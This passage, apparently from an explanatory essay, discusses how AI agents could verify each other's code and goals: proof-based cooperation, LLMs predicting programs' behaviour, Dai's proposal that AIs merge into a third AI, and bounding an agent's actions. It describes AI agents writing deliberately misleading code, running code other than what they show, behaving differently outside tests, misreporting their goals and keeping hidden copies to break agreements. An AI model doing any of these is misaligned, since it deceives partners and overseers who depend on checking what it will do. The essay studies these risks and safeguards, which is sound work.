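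Duclaux and colleagues found that an agent's cooperation can be hard to prove even when the agent is willing to cooperate. One of their programs looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, and cooperates if it finds none. It therefore cooperates with DupocBot. But to prove this, DupocBot has to prove that the other program's search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within DupocBot's limit. If it can't, DupocBot will defect against a program that cooperates with it. An agent that wants others to trust it should probably cooperate because it has found a proof, as FairBot does, or compare the two programs' text directly.

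### Reading code without proving anything

Searching through all proofs up to a useful length is impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs would do instead of running them. Agents that have to act today need a quicker way to read each other's code, which used to be very difficult. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the three best entries ignored it and played at random.

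Language models can read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate ten times in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one.

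Accuracy like this could be enough to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose a partner cooperates exactly when it predicts that an agent will, and its predictions are right with probability p. With the payoffs above, an agent that cooperates gets 3p on average. An agent that defects gets 1 when the partner predicts correctly and 5 when it doesn't, for an average of 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 88%, cooperating averages 2.64 and defecting averages 1.48.

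This calculation assumes that the partner is equally accurate about agents that try to mislead it. The programs in the test came from a public library and weren't written to fool a language model. In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Some copies were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive their opponents where it helped. Each pair played ten games, and between games each copy could see its opponent's last program and rewrite its own.

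Only the copies instructed to deceive often wrote misleading code, but they didn't earn substantially more than their opponents. A language model identified the misleading programs with the help of the author's private description of its strategy. Opponents never saw that description, so they would have found the misleading programs harder to spot.

In this experiment, the program's behavior was separate from its author's goal. An opponent who understood a submitted program's code didn't need to know whether its author was deceptive. The author's goal mattered again when the opponent had to guess what the next program would be like.

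Glass uses strategies written in English instead of code. Its nine strategies, each a short text, take turns deciding whether to split a sum equally with another strategy or keep it all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and applies the decider's strategy. "Mirror", which shares if and only if the other strategy would share with it, scored highest. The strategy that always shares came second to last, and the one that never shares came last.

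Another strategy shares with opponents that appear "cooperative or kind", which is closer to a judgment about goals. It made the same nine decisions as Mirror. Judging an opponent's character and predicting its conduct led to the same results in this small group, but the example of PrudentBot suggests that the results could easily differ in a larger one.

When Mirror meets a copy of itself, sharing and keeping are equally consistent with the text. The model chose to share, but it had nothing like Löb's theorem to justify that choice. Glass describes this as replacing proof with judgment, which is more robust to rewording but sometimes wrong.

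### Is the displayed code the code that runs?

In Glass's tournament, a strategy could do only what its text described, because the model applied that text. But an agent that sends a partner its source code might be running different code.

Suppose each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this would undo all the cooperation described above. A player could replace FairBot with a program that looks identical but defects, and collect 5. The other player can foresee this, so mutual defection is again the only equilibrium outcome, as it is when programs can't see each other's code.

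The theorem also applies to a partner who sees only test results, because the program's owner can change how it behaves outside the tests without the partner noticing. Tests can deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction.

An agent could give its partner partial evidence that it is running the code it shared. Some processors can sign a fingerprint of the program they have loaded, and the partner can compare it with the fingerprint of the code it received. An agent could also rebuild itself from scratch while the partner watches. In both cases, the partner has to trust the equipment, and the agent might have another copy elsewhere that runs different code.

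### Building a third agent

Dai proposed in 2008 that AIs could avoid much of this problem by merging, and compared them with companies. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to spend more to make sure employees serve the company's interests. Two AIs could merge without this added difficulty by building a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, then handing it all their information and assets.

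The old AIs would need to verify the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, because the old AIs would know what went into the new one and could choose a design that is easy to prove things about. If Dai is right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single one.

They would have to check the weights as carefully as the utility functions. Suppose the first AI values plan X at 10 and plan Y at 6, and the second values them at 2 and 7. With equal weights, the new AI prefers Y, by 6.5 to 6. If the first AI's weight is 0.6 and the second's is 0.4, the new AI prefers X, by 6.8 to 6.4.

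Dai's proposal seems to need the structural reading of "goal". On the dispositional reading, the old AIs would have to prove what the new one will do across a range of situations, including any it might meet after they are gone. On the interpretive reading, the new AI's goal is whichever one best explains its behavior, but a newly built AI hasn't done anything yet, so they would have to work from its design anyway. On the structural reading, they could install a component that calculates the weighted average of their utility functions and prove that this component alone selects the new AI's actions. They would also have to agree on what the variables in those functions refer to, and make sure the new AI keeps its objective if it rewrites itself.

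For a single prisoner's dilemma, a much simpler merger would be enough. Each player could submit a program to a trusted builder and hand over control of their move. If the programs are identical, the builder makes one machine that cooperates for both players. Otherwise it makes machines that defect. The players need to verify only a few lines of code, and the machine needs no goal. Dai's new AI needs a goal because it has to make decisions that its builders haven't thought of.

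In an online debate about such mergers in 2019, critics doubted that AIs would have utility functions that anyone could extract. An AI might act as though it were maximizing something, but whatever determined its choices would be somewhere inside a neural network. Defenders replied that AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that calculate utility, without writing the functions down, and have the new AI maximize a weighted average of those parts' outputs. AIs that couldn't do this would lose out to AIs that could, because those would gain from merging.

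The argument from competition works only if AIs with separable utility functions are nearly as capable as the others, and nobody knows whether they are. It also concerns which AIs will exist in the long run, so it doesn't help two AIs that want to merge now but don't have separable utility functions.

Isolating the right part of a network is also hard. Researchers have not found such a part in any large model, and Somani's small network learned to bypass the readable programs built into it. Even if both AIs isolated the right parts, the new AI would search for outcomes that the two parts score highly. But a network that scores familiar outcomes sensibly may give absurdly high scores to strange ones.

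Another difficulty is that an AI can gain by misreporting its goals. In the example with equal weights, the new AI would choose Y. If the first AI claimed to value Y at 0 instead of 6, Y's average would fall to 3.5 and the new AI would choose X, which the first AI prefers. The old AIs can verify that the new one maximizes the functions they gave it, but this doesn't show that those functions match their actual goals. To rule out such lies, each AI would have to prove something about its existing goals, which is the kind of task Dai hoped to avoid.

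The critics also pointed out that an AI might easily break its agreements if it can copy itself to any computer. Even if the partner verifies every line of the new AI's code, it may not know whether the other party has handed over everything it owns.

### What each demonstration would secure

An agent could offer a partner several kinds of evidence, and each has its own assumptions.

| What the agent demonstrates | What the partner checks | What the partner has to assume | What it secures |
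|---|---|---|---|
| The code that is running | A signed fingerprint, or a rebuild that the partner watches | The equipment is reliable, and no other copy acts for the agent | Any further proofs are about the right program |
| A bound on its actions | A proof that no run includes a forbidden action, such as a payment above 10 | This program is the one running, and it has no other way to cause the same harm | A limit on the partner's losses, whatever the agent wants |
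| A conditional commitment | A proof that it cooperates if the partner does | The axioms prove only truths, and both sides see the real code | Cooperation in the game that the proof describes |
| A decision procedure with an explicit objective | A proof that it always takes the option with the highest estimated score | Its estimates are reasonable, and its variables mean what the partner thinks | Pursuit of the objective in situations that nobody listed |
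| A goal in the full sense | The decision procedure, how it forms its estimates, and what its variables refer to | A theory of what goals are and what they refer to | Reason to expect the agent to pursue the same thing as it learns and changes |

Proving a bound on an agent's actions often gives a partner the most protection for the effort. Suppose a partner gives a trading program access to an account containing $100, and a proof shows that the program can never spend more than $10 in total without approval. The partner can't lose more than $10 through unapproved spending, even if the program is malicious. A proof that the program's objective is joint profit would not provide this protection, because the program could overestimate its chances and lose the whole $100.

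However, a program that never does anything satisfies every bound of this kind, so the partner needs another reason to think the program will be useful. For a simple task, a further proof about behavior can be enough, such as a proof that the program accepts any offer above a certain price. For a complicated task, the partner may have to ask what the program is trying to do.

### When behavior is enough

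A partner doesn't need to know an agent's goal if it can describe the relevant situations, say what the agent should do in each, and get a proof that the agent will do it. For example, a program that holds a buyer's payment for goods should pay the seller if the goods arrive by Friday and refund the buyer if they don't. Once both parties have a proof that the program does this, they don't need to settle whether it has the goal of being fair.

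A proof about behavior can cover many situations, as long as a rule covers them. For example, a proof that a program never pays more than the invoice amount holds for every possible invoice. Proofs about behavior can produce cooperation even when a partner expects its counterpart to be selfish, as the two FairBots show. These proofs also don't depend on a theory of what goals are, so the parties have less to disagree about.

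Goals are much harder to do without when someone delegates an open-ended task. Dai's new AI would control everything its builders owned, perhaps for centuries. If the builders could specify the right action for every situation the AI would face, they could list those actions in a table and wouldn't need an intelligent successor.

Limiting the new AI's actions would help only a little. A low spending limit would prevent it from wasting its builders' assets, but also from building a factory. The builders could instead ask for a proof of good results, such as a profit of at least 5% a year, but that would require a model of the economy that stays reliable for as long as the AI operates. They can already state a requirement that the AI choose whatever it estimates will have the highest weighted average utility, which applies even to situations they have never imagined.

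The builders could not prove this from the new AI's behavior alone, though someone who prefers proofs about behavior might argue that they could. If the AI published its estimates for every option before choosing, anyone could check that it always took the option with the highest number. But an AI that favored an option for other reasons could publish a high estimate for it. To rule this out, the builders would have to prove how the AI arrives at its estimates, which depends on its internal structure.

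A proof about the new AI's structure would also be limited, because it would show only that the AI pursues a certain formula. Pursuing that formula might turn out badly in situations the AI's builders hadn't considered. This is a serious risk for a merger, because the old AIs would no longer be around to correct the mistake.

A more cautious partner could divide an open-ended task into shorter ones. It might give the agent a small budget for a month, with a proof about what it can do in that time, and then decide whether to renew. Each proof would have to cover only a month's situations, which are easier to foresee than a century's. Dai's two AIs could do the same by staying in existence and approving each of the new AI's large decisions. They would then have to supervise it continually, which is the main burden Dai hoped a merger would avoid.
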